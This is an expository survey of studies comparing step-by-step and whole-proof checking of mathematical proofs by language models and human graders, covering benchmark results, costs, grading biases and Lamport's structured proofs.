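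Zhou and colleagues made a checker stricter or more lenient without further training by changing its internal activations at paragraph breaks. A stricter checker caught more errors but rejected more sound work. They trained a simple probe to estimate from the activations whether a solution was sound, then made the checker more lenient if it seemed sound and stricter if it didn't. On ProcessBench, a 1.7-billion-parameter model adjusted this way scored 3.7 points higher than it did with voting, using a quarter of the computation. A checker can therefore have a low balanced F1 because it is too strict or too lenient, as well as because it is weak at mathematics.

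A checker's score also depends on which model wrote the proof. All three solvers, used as checkers, caught errors at the highest rate in Claude Sonnet 4's solutions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had their lowest catch rates on Gemini's solutions. Gemini accepted 93% of its own correct steps and 85% of GPT-5's. A checker's catch rate on one model's proofs may therefore be a poor guide to its catch rate on another's.

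Pandit and colleagues find it somewhat encouraging that a model checking its own solutions nearly always judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. This is a low bar, because a checker that accepted every step would match the share written correctly without catching any errors.

### Thinking longer, voting and wording the question

Letting a model reason for longer improved its checking. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, balanced F1 on steps rose from 61% to 75% for GPT-OSS-120B and from 60% to 71% for GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-5 gained about nine points.

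Repeating a quick check barely improved the score when Pandit and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B judge each solution up to 16 times at the lowest setting and took a majority vote on every step. They suggest that checking steps is a sequential task, so many hurried judgements cannot replace a careful one. The voting rule may also be a reason, since a majority vote discards objections that appear in only a few of the checks.

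Later results support the second explanation. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) had several models, or several copies of one model, independently list the faults in a solution and then debate them. With three copies of GPT-OSS-120B, balanced F1 on steps rose from about 69% for the best single copy to 82%. Majority voting scored 9 to 26 points lower than debate across the panels of models, because the models rarely agreed on the exact step. Simply keeping every objection gave most of the benefit and beat debate on two of the six panels.

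A model's score also depends on how it is asked to find the first wrong step. It can be asked for that step directly, or it can be asked to judge every step, and the first one it marks wrong is taken as its answer. Compared with asking directly, using the step verdicts raised balanced F1 for 12 of the 23 general models and lowered it for the other 11.

| Checker | Asked directly | Worked out from step verdicts |
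|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.7% | 75.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 62.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45.3% | 57.8% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 45.2% | 33.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 31.4% | 23.3% |

The stronger models mostly improved. Pandit and colleagues think judging every step makes a model look more closely, which helps only if it can judge the steps well. Some weak models mainly became more lenient. Qwen2.5-72B's pass rate rose from 43% to 90% while its catch rate fell from 10% to 6%, so the average of the two rose from 26% to 48% even though the model caught a smaller share of errors. The researchers advise trying both prompts on each checker.

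### Hard2Verify scores in 2026

Wang, Singh and colleagues ran newer models on the step task in August 2026. For every row except the first, they used their own prompt to have the models list faults with step numbers, explanations and severities.

| Checker | Balanced F1, steps |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, original prompt | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.9% |
| Three copies of GPT-OSS-120B, with debate | 82.3% |
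| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 69.4% |

On Hard2Verify, GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5 had a year earlier. The test has only 200 solutions, so GPT-5.4's score has a margin of error of about plus or minus three points, and a small improvement could have gone unnoticed. Hard2Verify still separates other models, but its top scores have stayed at about 85%. The published results do not show whether the checkers or the annotators made the remaining errors.

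Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro had different prompts, so the newer model's lower score (69.5% against 83.1%) may not mean it is a worse checker. The original prompt tells the checker to mark every step that rests on an error. A checker that lists faults may name only the step where the mistake occurs, like the one that rejects only #5 in the proof about 12. This would lower its catch rate even if it found the mistake. GPT-OSS-120B also scored about five points lower with the newer prompt.

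The three copies of GPT-OSS-120B cost $12 for all 200 solutions, compared with $79 for one pass by Opus 4.6. Several teams also use Hard2Verify to compare checking methods, but not all of them score the same thing. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* reports precision and recall on steps, while Huang and colleagues report balanced F1 on whole solutions.

### Short-answer problems and proofs

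Only about 10% of ProcessBench's problems are open-ended, compared with 78.5% of Hard2Verify's. The rest of ProcessBench's problems have a short final answer, so a checker can solve the problem itself and compare answers. If they differ, it can conclude that the solution contains a mistake without reading the steps.

About 1,700 of the 2,221 flawed solutions in ProcessBench have a wrong final answer, and all the sound ones have a right answer. If the task were only to accept or reject each solution, a checker that just compared final answers would catch 77% of the flawed solutions and pass all the sound ones, for a balanced F1 of 87%. ProcessBench prevents this by asking for the location of the error. Even so, a wrong answer shows that there is an error, which makes the error easier to find. A proof of a stated claim lacks this clue, because a flawed proof ends with the same line as a sound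 one.

A low ProcessBench score is a good reason not to trust a checker with proofs, but a high score is much weaker evidence in its favour, as the drops in Llama 3.3 70B's and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B's scores on Hard2Verify show. We can't tell how much of these drops comes from the missing final answers, because Hard2Verify also has harder problems, stronger solvers and stricter standards of justification.

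For a team with its own prover, the most relevant test is a sample of that prover's proofs. The sample needs many sound proofs. Hard2Verify has only 42, so GPT-5's 86% pass rate on whole solutions is compatible with a true rate from about 72% to 93%. If the proofs cite their premises, annotators need only mark which steps are valid, and a program can follow the citations to find inherited errors. The same labels then give the first error, the wrong steps under either rule for inherited errors, and the verdict on the whole proof.

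## Step checking and whole-proof grading by models compared

A model that judges each step in a separate query usually rejects more flawed proofs than one that grades the whole proof once, but it also tends to reject more sound ones. Researchers disagree about whether this tradeoff is worthwhile, but they tested different arrangements, most of which left all or most of the proof visible in every query. Few of their results therefore apply to checks where the model sees only a step and its cited premises.

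### One query per step

The trade-off had already appeared on simple puzzles. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 2,186 solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically and closing brackets correctly. They asked several models to find the first wrong step in each solution, using three methods. In the first, the model read the whole solution and named the step in one query. In the second, it answered yes or no about each step in a separate query, which showed the solution only up to that step. The third added reasoning before each answer. The table gives GPT-4's results, averaged over the five kinds of puzzle.

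| Arrangement | Finds the first mistake | Passes a sound solution |
|---|---|---|
| One query for the whole solution | 35% | 84% |
| One yes-or-no query per step | 50% | 78% |
| One query per step, with reasoning | 44% | 36% |

Separate yes-or-no queries look like a good bargain here. Adding reasoning does not, although the averages hide large differences. On puzzles about tracking shuffled objects, reasoning raised the share of mistakes found from 63% to 92%, while on logic puzzles it cut the share from 67% to 11%. (The logic puzzles had only six sound solutions, and GPT-4 with reasoning rejected all six. Without them its average pass rate is 45%.)

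Tyen and colleagues suggest that every query has some chance of raising an objection, so a model given more queries will reject more sound solutions. The bracket puzzles fit this explanation. Their solutions were by far the longest, averaging 24.5 steps, and GPT-4's pass rate on them fell from 98% with one query to 79% with a yes-or-no query per step and 14% when it also reasoned about each step.

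Mahdavi and colleagues, an NVIDIA-led team, found a similar pattern on proofs. They had GPT-OSS-120B judge 429 proofs from recent contests. Experts had scored each proof out of 7, and proofs that got a 6 or 7 counted as sound. For step checking, the model judged each highlighted step in a separate query, and a proof passed only if every step passed.

Step checking had 89.4% precision and 36.4% recall (here the pass rate), compared with 73.6% and 78.5% for whole-proof grading. The catch rates in the next table follow from the paper's published precision, recall and accuracy, but are not in the paper itself.

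| How GPT-OSS-120B judged the proofs | Catch rate | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whole proof, standard prompt | 92% | 79% |
| One query per step | 99% | 36% |
| Whole proof, strict prompt | over 99% | 26% |

Out of 1,000 such proofs, step checking would accept about 80 sound ones and 9 flawed ones, while whole-proof grading with the standard prompt would accept about 172 sound ones and 62 flawed ones.

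Mahdavi and colleagues concluded that whole-proof grading works best, since its accuracy was 89% against 85% for step checking. Accuracy counts false acceptances and false rejections equally. With this mix of proofs, step checking is the better choice if a false acceptance is at least about 1.8 times as harmful as a false rejection. The researchers think step checking may reject sound proofs because it requires every step to pass, and they suggest looking for a better rule.

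The last row of the table shows that a model can become just as strict without a separate query for each step. The standard prompt tells the model to accept a proof that would earn at least 5 points out of 7. The strict prompt, which comes from a system for solving olympiad problems, tells it to accept a proof only if every step is rigorously justified. Switching to the strict prompt lowered the pass rate more than switching to one query per step did.

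The strict prompt also instructs the model to go through the proof step by step within its single query. A third prompt also includes an instruction to review each step in sequence. With that prompt, the model caught 91% of flawed proofs and passed 67% of sound ones, so the instruction alone does not explain the strictness. The standard for accepting a proof seems to matter more than the order in which the model reads it.

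A prompt that looks balanced on one set of proofs may not be balanced on another. On 204 proofs from 2025 contests, the model accepted 99% of the sound proofs with the standard prompt, but more than half of the proofs it accepted were flawed. With the strict prompt, 94% of the proofs it accepted were sound, but it accepted only 45% of the sound ones.

### Signs that have nothing to do with the mathematics

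Mahdavi and colleagues prefer whole-proof grading, but they do not think it is reliable. One of their worries is that a grader can score well without following the argument. They tested a crude rule on the test proofs of the Open Proof Corpus. The rule marks a proof right if the text contains a row of three hyphens and the problem does not mention a triangle, and wrong otherwise. It gave the correct verdict on 65% of the proofs, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1.

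The rule works because models often get geometry wrong, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, often separate sections with three hyphens. A small classifier given only a numerical summary of each text reached 75% accuracy, compared with 71% for Claude Sonnet 4. Scoring 75% on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a checker can find a mistake.

Training may make this worse. Mahdavi and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on human verdicts from the same corpus. On the 2025 contest proofs, the share of its accepted proofs that were sound rose from 23% to 54%. They then tested it on solutions to 19 hard problems with numerical answers. Half of the solutions had the right answer. The trained model accepted only 17% of these, down from 67% before training, and the share of its accepted solutions with the right answer rose only from 60%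 to 63%. It had become much stricter but not noticeably better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers suspect it had learned to spot proofs written in a careless style.

GPT-5 accepted 7 of 48 flawed proofs, even though a weaker model, GPT-OSS-120B, had written them. Giving GPT-5 a correct solution to compare with did not solve the problem, and neither did taking a majority vote over five judgements.

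### How much comes from the list of errors

Guo and colleagues had tested almost the same arrangement a few months earlier and recommended it. Their program splits a solution into steps and sends the model one query per step. Each query contains the whole solution, but the model judges only whether that step follows from what comes before it. A solution passes only if every step does. They also gave some of the checkers their list of error types, which lets readers separate the effect of the list from the effect of splitting.

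The test set was 204 solutions to contest problems by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The scores are F1 with flawed solutions as the positives.

| Checker | Whole solution | Step by step | Whole solution, with list | Step by step, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 53% | 58% | 67% | 74% |
| o1-mini | 61% | 69% | 65% | 71% |
| Qwen3-32B | 63% | 72% | 77% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76% | 74% | 83% | 83% |

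On average, splitting added about 5 points whether or not the prompt included the list, and the list added about 10. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best checker without splitting or the list, gained almost nothing from splitting. Step checking cost about 2.6 times as much as one query per solution. Guo and colleagues point out that Gemini 2.0 Flash with step checking and the list matched the score of a single query to Gemini 2.5 Pro for about a tenth of the price, but it came within a point of that score with the list alone.

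The gains look larger on long solutions. Among those with more than nine steps, splitting raised QwQ-32B's score from 67% to 86% when both versions had the list. But the solutions averaged five steps and the longest had 13, which means few can have had more than nine. The scores in this group are all simple fractions such as 2/3, 6/7 and 4/9, as you would expect from a handful of solutions.

A bigger problem is that these scores barely measure how well a checker recognizes sound solutions. Of the 146 solutions to problems with a final answer, 88 were flawed, so a checker that rejected all 146 would score 75%. On the 62 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the best score was 97.5%. A checker that rejected all 62 solutions would get the same score if 59 of them were flawed. Guo and colleagues do not report how many sound solutions their step checker rejected.

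### Checking again or looking closer

A check that queries a model many times has an advantage over a single query because the model gets more chances to find the error. A fair test therefore compares step checking with repeated whole-proof checks. Mahdavi and colleagues noticed that when GPT-OSS-120B judged a proof several times, it often found the mistake at least once, even if most of its judgements missed it.

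Huang and colleagues made this comparison. All of their methods use the any-objection rule:

- The model checks the whole proof up to 12 times.
- The model checks the proof in chunks of a few lines, once each.
- The model checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter (progressive halving).

Queries about chunks, halves and quarters also include the full proof, but the model must look for errors only in the specified part. The program splits proofs by line count, so a part may not be a complete argument.

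On the 1,000 olympiad proofs in IMO-GradingBench, progressive halving raised GPT-5-mini's catch rate from about 66% to 82% but lowered its pass rate from 92% to 85%. The 66% is calculated from the published balanced F1 and pass rate. The next table compares costs on a sample of 300 of these proofs.

| Model and method | Balanced F1 | Cost per proof |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, one whole-proof check | 78% | $0.006 |
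| GPT-5-mini, 12 whole-proof checks | 87% | $0.071 |
| GPT-5-mini, progressive halving | 85% | $0.014 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, one whole-proof check | 52% | $0.001 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 12 whole-proof checks | 77% | $0.018 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, progressive halving | 79% | $0.005 |

Twelve whole-proof checks do about as well as progressive halving, so halving does not seem to find errors that repeated checks would never find. But for GPT-5-mini, it used a fifth as much compute as the 12 checks, and Huang and colleagues found that with equal compute it did better than both repeated whole-proof checks and checking in fixed chunks. Halving also used tokens more efficiently than letting GPT-5-mini reason for longer. The results of checking in fixed chunks varied more between sets of proofs, and this method used as much compute on obvious errors as on subtle ones.

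The check was also used inside a problem solver, where Gemini 3 Pro wrote solutions to the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and revised them when a check found an error. Graded by hand, its first attempts earned 13 points out of 42. Revising with 12 whole-proof checks raised the score to 17, and revising with halving raised it to 22 with a quarter fewer tokens. Four of the five points separating the two methods came from one problem, so this is weak evidence that halving is better.

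### Rejections that turned out to be right

Part of the fall in GPT-5-mini's pass rate may not be real. Huang and colleagues read some of the proofs that the human graders had marked fully correct but the halving method had rejected, and sorted the objections into three kinds.

| Checker | Proofs read | Mistaken objection | Minor, easily fixed | Critical error or gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
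| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

In half of the 20 proofs that GPT-5-mini had supposedly rejected wrongly, it had found a serious error that the graders missed. If those 20 proofs are typical, and the proofs it accepted were as sound as their grades say, its real pass rate was about 92% instead of 85%. Grading errors explain few of the weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B's supposedly wrong rejections, since nearly all of its objections were mistaken.

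The audit has limits. The people who read the proofs had designed the method and knew the checker's objections, which may have swayed them. They also looked only at labels that counted against the checker, not at proofs that both it and the graders had rejected, where it may have been right for the wrong reason. Still, any team that measures a strict checker against human grades should read a sample of the disagreements before deciding that the checker is too strict.

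### Rewriting the proof before checking it

The methods above all work on the proof as its author wrote it. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* tests the module format from earlier sections, in which a model rewrites the proof and then checks each module, seeing only the statements that module relies on. Of the comparisons here, this is the closest to checking steps with cited premises. The researchers compared it with a single query about the original text on three sets of proofs. On the first two sets, they repeated both methods up to eight times and kept every objection.

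On Hard2Verify, GPT-5.4 mini found about 90% of the wrong steps with either method after eight runs. The module check wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per solution and more often found every wrong step in a flawed solution. The result was less clear for verdicts on whole solutions, because the module check caught many more of the flawed ones but was not always more precise.

The researchers then removed parts of the procedure to see what mattered. Three of these tests bear on the comparison with whole-proof grading:

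- A single query that received the original solution together with its rewrite did better than a single query with the original alone. Some of the benefit therefore comes from the rewriting, before anyone checks the modules separately.
- The full procedure did better still, so the separate checks help too.
- Checking each original step in its own query, with the whole solution in view and no rewriting, made the model more cautious about objecting. It took six rounds, or about 56 queries per solution, to find as many wrong steps as one ordinary query.

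The last result is surprising because Mahdavi and colleagues found that the same arrangement made GPT-OSS-120B far stricter. A likely reason is that Hard2Verify counts inherited errors as wrong steps. A model that finds a mistake in a single query can mark all the steps that rest on it, but with separate queries it has to find the original mistake again each time. The ablation measured how many wrong steps the model found, and a checker can miss many of those while still rejecting most flawed proofs.

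For the second set, the researchers searched arXiv, the main online repository for mathematics papers, for notes in which authors admitted a mistake in an earlier version. They collected 100 papers with 109 known errors. In one note, the author wrote that the proof of Lemma 5 was incorrect and that they no longer knew whether the main result was true. The checker had to list where the errors were.

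After eight runs, GPT-5.4 mini missed roughly 40% of the known errors with either the module check or the single query, and it reported several other errors per paper. The module check found more of the known errors than the single query and raised fewer unmatched objections. It also did better when the researchers tried smaller and larger versions of GPT-5.4 on 35 of the papers. Some unmatched objections may be real errors that the authors never mentioned, so the true precision of both methods may be higher than measured. A match in location does not prove that the checker identified the actual mistake, since it could have objected to the same passage for another reason. Because every paper had an error, the test does not measure how often either method rejects a sound paper.

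The third set avoids the problem of location. It has 16 AI-written proofs from the second round of First Proof, all ones on which the referees agreed. Thirteen contained a total of 24 errors, and three were essentially flawless. To get credit, the checker had to describe the same error as the referees, and GPT-5.5 decided whether the descriptions matched.

| GPT-5.5, one run | Share of errors found | Share of objections that matched |
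|---|---|---|
| Whole proof | 54% | 76% |
| Module by module | 66% | 77% |

The module check found about three more of the 24 errors without raising a larger share of false alarms. Both methods could search the web and were told to look for counterexamples, so the gain did not come from those. With more runs, the module check reached 71%, while repeating the whole-proof check found hardly anything new. This is the best evidence that checking a proof in pieces can find errors that repetition alone does not, and it contrasts with the olympiad results of Huang and colleagues. However, the test was very small, and its three sound proofs are too few to estimate a pass rate.

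*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* reports a result in the same direction on a different selection of First Proof submissions, where the plain sentence-by-sentence check did slightly better than whole-proof grading.

### Whole-proof graders in late 2026

Whole-proof grading has improved too, particularly when the grader has a correct solution to compare with. Grayzel gave models a reference solution to each problem and had them grade proofs from IMO-GradingBench as pass or fail. On a sample of 200 proofs, the open model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human graders 87.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed 85.5% of the time. The grading cost $0.32 with GPT-OSS-120B and $32.45 with Opus. GPT-OSS-120B's score was the best of four runs, which averaged 85%, so the two models performed about equally well.

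On all 1,000 proofs, the published precision and recall imply that GPT-OSS-120B caught 82% of the flawed proofs and passed 89% of the sound ones, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash caught 90% and passed 81%. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini on the same benchmark without a reference solution, and it caught only about 66% with one whole-proof check. The figures are not strictly comparable. Grayzel counted a proof as sound if it earned 6 or 7 points, while Huang and colleagues required all 7, so their flawed proofs included those that lost a single point, which are harder to catch.

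Someone checking a new theorem has no reference solution. The judges in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* had none either, and Grayzel notes that the cheap models were about 10% less accurate than the best.

Ospanov and colleagues found that reference solutions also matter for finer grades. They had 14 models grade their 48 doctored olympiad solutions on the 7-point scale and measured agreement with experts by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It weights each miss by the square of its size, so a four-point miss counts 16 times as much as a one-point miss.

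Agreement between two experts was 0.76. No model reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best model reached 0.53 without them. A majority vote over 16 gradings raised agreement by about 5% compared with a single grading. Having a trained reward model pick one of the 16 was mostly worse than the vote.

MABGrader uses repeated queries in a more structured way. The model writes an argument for each possible grade from 0 to 7, rates how fair each argument is, and uses most of its remaining queries on the grades that look promising. Compared with a majority vote, this raised agreement with experts from 0.45 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.30 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B. The arguments refer to the reference solution and the marking scheme, so the method cannot grade a proof of a new result.

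### Why the studies disagree

The table puts the comparisons side by side. Each cell gives the result for whole-proof grading first and for checking in pieces second.

| Study | Proofs and checker | Text shown with each piece | Errors caught | Sound work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tyen and colleagues | Puzzles, GPT-4 | Everything up to the step | 35% → 50% of first mistakes | 84% → 78% passed |
| Guo and colleagues | 204 contest solutions, four models | Whole solution | F1 changed by −2 to +9 points | Not reported |
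| Mahdavi and colleagues | 429 contest proofs, GPT-OSS-120B | Whole proof | 92% → 99% of flawed proofs | 79% → 36% passed |
| Huang and colleagues | 1,000 olympiad proofs, GPT-5-mini | Whole proof | 66% → 82% of flawed proofs | 92% → 85% passed |
| *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* | 200 olympiad solutions, GPT-5.4 mini, eight runs | Statements the module relies on | About 90% of wrong steps both times | 28% fewer false alarms |
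| *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* | 16 research proofs, GPT-5.5 | Statements the module relies on | 54% → 66% of errors | Only three sound proofs |

Part of the disagreement comes from how F1 was calculated. Guo et al. and Mahdavi et al. tested nearly the same arrangement, but Guo et al. counted flawed solutions as positives, while Mahdavi et al. counted sound ones. In Mahdavi et al.'s results, switching to step checking lowered F1 from 76% to 52%. If they had counted flawed proofs as positives, the same verdicts would have given 93% before the switch and 91% after. Step checking rejected many sound proofs, but this barely lowers F1 for flawed proofs when most of the proofs are flawed.

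A checker's measured accuracy also depends on which scores count as sound. Mahdavi and colleagues treat a proof that earned 6 points out of 7 as sound, while Huang and colleagues treat it as flawed. If a strict checker objects to the small fault that lost the point, its objection therefore counts as a mistake in the first study and a success in the second.

The methods differed in how many sound proofs they rejected mainly because the model objected more readily in some than in others, and less because of the number of queries. In the halving method, a sound proof must pass six more checks after the whole-proof check, and these rejected only about 7% of the remaining sound proofs, or a little over 1% per check. The step check of Mahdavi and colleagues passed just 36% of sound proofs, which implies a false alarm on about 10% of queries if a typical proof had ten steps and the mistakes were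 independent. Huang and colleagues told the model to let small, fixable faults pass. In the module check, the calibrating model determines which objections are serious.

Extra queries harm stronger checkers less because more of their objections are right, as the audit by Huang and colleagues clearly shows. It is uncertain whether stronger checkers also benefit less. Splitting barely helped the best of the four checkers that Guo and colleagues tested, but the module check kept its advantage with every size of GPT-5.4.

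A longer proof gives a step checker more opportunities for a false alarm, as in the bracket puzzles, and gives a whole-proof grader more text in which to miss an error. The module check found more errors than the single query in research papers, but the two found about the same number of wrong steps in the much shorter olympiad solutions. This fits the idea that checking in pieces helps most when the proof is long, although the papers also contain harder mathematics.

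Context is the hardest factor to judge from these studies. In the two studies that showed the whole proof with every step or chunk and reported pass rates, models rejected sound proofs more often, but neither study tested hiding the rest of the proof. Ling and colleagues and Mukherjee and colleagues did test this on short problems, and found that models caught more errors on average when they saw only the premises. The module check limits what the model sees and raised fewer false alarms, but it also rewrites the proof and filters the objections. Nobody has yet varied only the amount of text shown to the model, using hard proofs that already cite their premises.

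The module check also uses many more queries than the whole-proof check. One run takes a query to rewrite the solution, about ten to check the modules, one to weigh the objections, and more if the program compares the rewrite with the original. The researchers plotted their results by number of runs, so they compared one run of the module check with one query of the whole-proof check. Even eight whole-proof checks use fewer queries than one run of the module check. Repeating the whole-proof check did not close the gap in their tests, but they did not give it an equal number of queries.

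A team can avoid most of these problems when it compares the two methods on its own proofs. It can repeat the whole-proof check until it uses as much compute as the step check, have both methods reject a proof on any objection, and adjust the prompts until both pass the same share of sound proofs. Whichever method then catches more of the flawed proofs is the better checker for that team's proofs.

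## Whether steps help human graders find errors

It is still an open question whether marking proofs step by step makes human graders more accurate. None of the studies described here had one group mark proofs step by step and a comparable group mark the same proofs as a whole. There is indirect evidence that clear structure helps people find mistakes, but most of it comes from one author's experience and from experiments with grade-school word problems.

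### How reliable human graders are

For the Open Proof Corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues recruited 13 judges who had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it. The judges graded 5,062 proofs by six models in four weeks. Because some proofs had two judges, each judge graded about 430 on average, too many to spend hours on every one.

Judges saw the problem, the official solution if there was one, and the proof, but didn't know which model had written the proof. They marked the whole proof correct or incorrect and gave a short reason. Comments on individual sentences were optional. Judges could decline a proof that was too convoluted or outside their expertise, and they flagged less than 3% of the proofs as uncertain.

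The results list the judges' 90.4% rate of agreement as human accuracy. That is a fair yardstick for GPT-5, whose verdicts matched the human ones 89.3% of the time, but it understates how often a judge was right. If each judge errs with probability p and their mistakes are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904

This gives p ≈ 5%, so a single judge would be right about 95% of the time.

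The same disagreement rate gives a rough estimate of how many flawed proofs each judge caught, since the judges disagreed mostly over missed errors. Suppose the judges never rejected a sound proof and, as the labels suggest, 57% of the proofs were flawed. To produce the observed disagreement, each judge would have to miss about 9% of the flawed proofs and catch about 91%.

Both estimates are too high if judges tend to overlook the same errors, because two judges who miss the same mistake agree on the wrong verdict. The audit by Huang and colleagues showed that expert graders do miss serious errors.

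Published papers contain errors too. In *Errors in Proofs*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport examined 51 reviews by a mathematician who read papers carefully before reviewing them. By Lamport's count, 17 of the papers contained a false statement that the author had believed. The sample is small and comes from one reviewer, but all the papers had gone through the usual publication process.

### An experiment that would settle it

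A direct test would randomly assign qualified graders to three groups:

- One group reads each proof as ordinary prose and gives a single verdict.
- Another reads the same proof as numbered steps with cited premises, and also gives a single verdict.
- The last group reads the numbered version and marks every step before giving a verdict on the proof.

Comparing the prose group with the group that gives one verdict on numbered steps would test whether the layout helps graders find errors, and comparing the two groups that read numbered steps would test whether marking each step helps. Researchers should make the prose versions by removing only the numbers and citations, because rewriting a proof more freely could add or fix a mistake.

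All the groups need the same time per proof, because the people marking steps might otherwise find more errors only by looking longer. The errors should be real mistakes by models, and about half of the proofs should be sound, so that the test measures how often graders accept sound proofs as well as how often they catch errors. A separate panel with plenty of time would have to decide beforehand which proofs are sound, and the graders would need to know how much detail a proof must contain.

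The test would need about 430 verdicts on flawed proofs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 90% to 95%. In practice it would need more, because verdicts by the same grader or on the same proof are not independent.

### Lamport's structured proofs

Lamport has argued for decades that mathematicians should stop writing proofs as prose. In his style, a proof is a list of numbered steps, and each step has its own short proof that names the facts it uses. If that proof gets complicated, it becomes a numbered list one level down. The last step of every list is "Q.E.D.", which stands for the claim being proved, so the author has to explain why the earlier steps establish it.

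Lamport (2011), in *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, tries this on a four-sentence proof from Michael Spivak's textbook *Calculus*. The claim is that if a function f has a positive derivative f′ everywhere on an interval, then f is increasing there. Split into steps, Spivak's proof looks like this:

- #1. Let a and b be two points in the interval with a < b.
- #2. (by #1 and the mean value theorem) Some x between a and b has f′(x) = (f(b) − f(a)) / (b − a).
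- #3. (by #1 and the hypothesis) f′(x) > 0 for all x between a and b.
- #4. (by #2, #3) (f(b) − f(a)) / (b − a) > 0.
- #5. (by #1, #4) f(b) > f(a).

Lamport finds three gaps in the proof. Nothing justifies step #1, because Spivak's definition allows an interval with only one point. The last line is not the claim itself, and the proof doesn't explain why that line is enough to prove the claim. The proof also uses the mean value theorem, which requires f to be continuous, without citing the theorem that shows it is. To close the first two gaps, Lamport changes step #1 to "It suffices to assume that a < b and prove f(b) > f(a)", which follows from the definition of an increasing function, and ends the proof with a Q.E.D. step.

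Spivak's proof is still sound, and Lamport accepts that a mathematician would easily fill these gaps. The example therefore shows a risk as well as a benefit, because a grader who had to approve every line and took #1 literally might reject a correct textbook proof.

Lamport reports finding more serious errors. In one case, he was preparing a class on the Schroeder–Bernstein theorem, which is about the sizes of infinite sets, and started from a half-page proof in John Kelley's *General Topology*. He had written five pages of explanation when he realised that the proof was wrong. About twenty years later he wanted to use it as an example of a wrong proof, but it seemed correct however often he reread it. Lamport (1993) writes in *How to Write a Proof* that he then began rewriting it as a structured proof and found the error again within minutes.

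He also rewrote the proofs in a paper with Martín Abadi. Both of them had found the original proofs convincing, but almost every one contained a serious mistake, even though the theorems were true. In their next project, attempts to write structured proofs repeatedly showed that a conjecture was false.

This is testimony from the method's inventor, and nobody rewrote the same proofs in equally careful prose for comparison. The first time Lamport found Kelley's error, he was adding ordinary explanation, so the extra detail may have mattered more than the format. The second time, he had reason to expect an error. He also found these mistakes by writing proofs out, while a grader usually reads someone else's proof.

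The structured format doesn't guarantee that people will find errors either. A mathematician told Lamport that he had written a structured version of Kelley's proof and still couldn't find the error. He found it only after hours of work, when he typed up his handwritten version to send to Lamport. Lamport concludes that structured proofs make it possible to avoid errors, but that avoiding them still takes care.

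### How mathematicians read proofs

Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, asked eight mathematicians to think aloud while they judged arguments in number theory. Four of the arguments were short attempts to prove that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n. The other four were at the level of an advanced undergraduate course, and most of the mathematicians ran out of time before reaching the last ones.

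Altogether, the mathematicians read 225 assertions that they could have questioned. They accepted 122 at once without comment, rejected 20, and could not decide about six. They were unsure at first about the remaining 77 but came to accept them. They wrote or described a full subproof for only 15 of these, gave an informal argument for 33, and relied on examples alone for 19. One mathematician accepted that 3ᵃ + 1 leaves remainder 2 on division by 8 for every even a after trying only a = 2.

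The claim about 3ᵃ + 1 is true, and many of the assertions the mathematicians accepted at once were probably easy. Still, marking steps might help when graders accept assertions this quickly. A grader who has to record a verdict on every line may stop at some they would otherwise pass over, although they could also tick each line without thinking.

One of the short arguments went directly from n × n = 3x to "3 divides n". All eight mathematicians saw that Euclid's lemma would justify this step, but they did not know whether the student was allowed to assume it. Five rejected the argument, each with some reservation. In the premise-cited format, the student would have had to cite the lemma, and the mathematicians could have checked the list of given facts to see whether it was allowed.

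Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), recorded the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates as they judged six short proofs. The mathematicians moved back and forth between consecutive lines more than the students did, and spent less of their time looking at formulas (45% versus 55%). Inglis and Alcock think the mathematicians were working out the unstated reasons that connect one line to the next. Citations could save a reader some of this work by showing which earlier lines a step uses, but the reader would still have to judge whether the step follows.

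The mathematicians split six to six on one proof, about a limit involving the number e. Some who rejected it objected that it did not state its definitions or that it left too many assumptions unstated. Step marking alone wouldn't resolve disagreements like this one about how much a proof must spell out, and it might give graders more lines to disagree about if they have not agreed on a standard.

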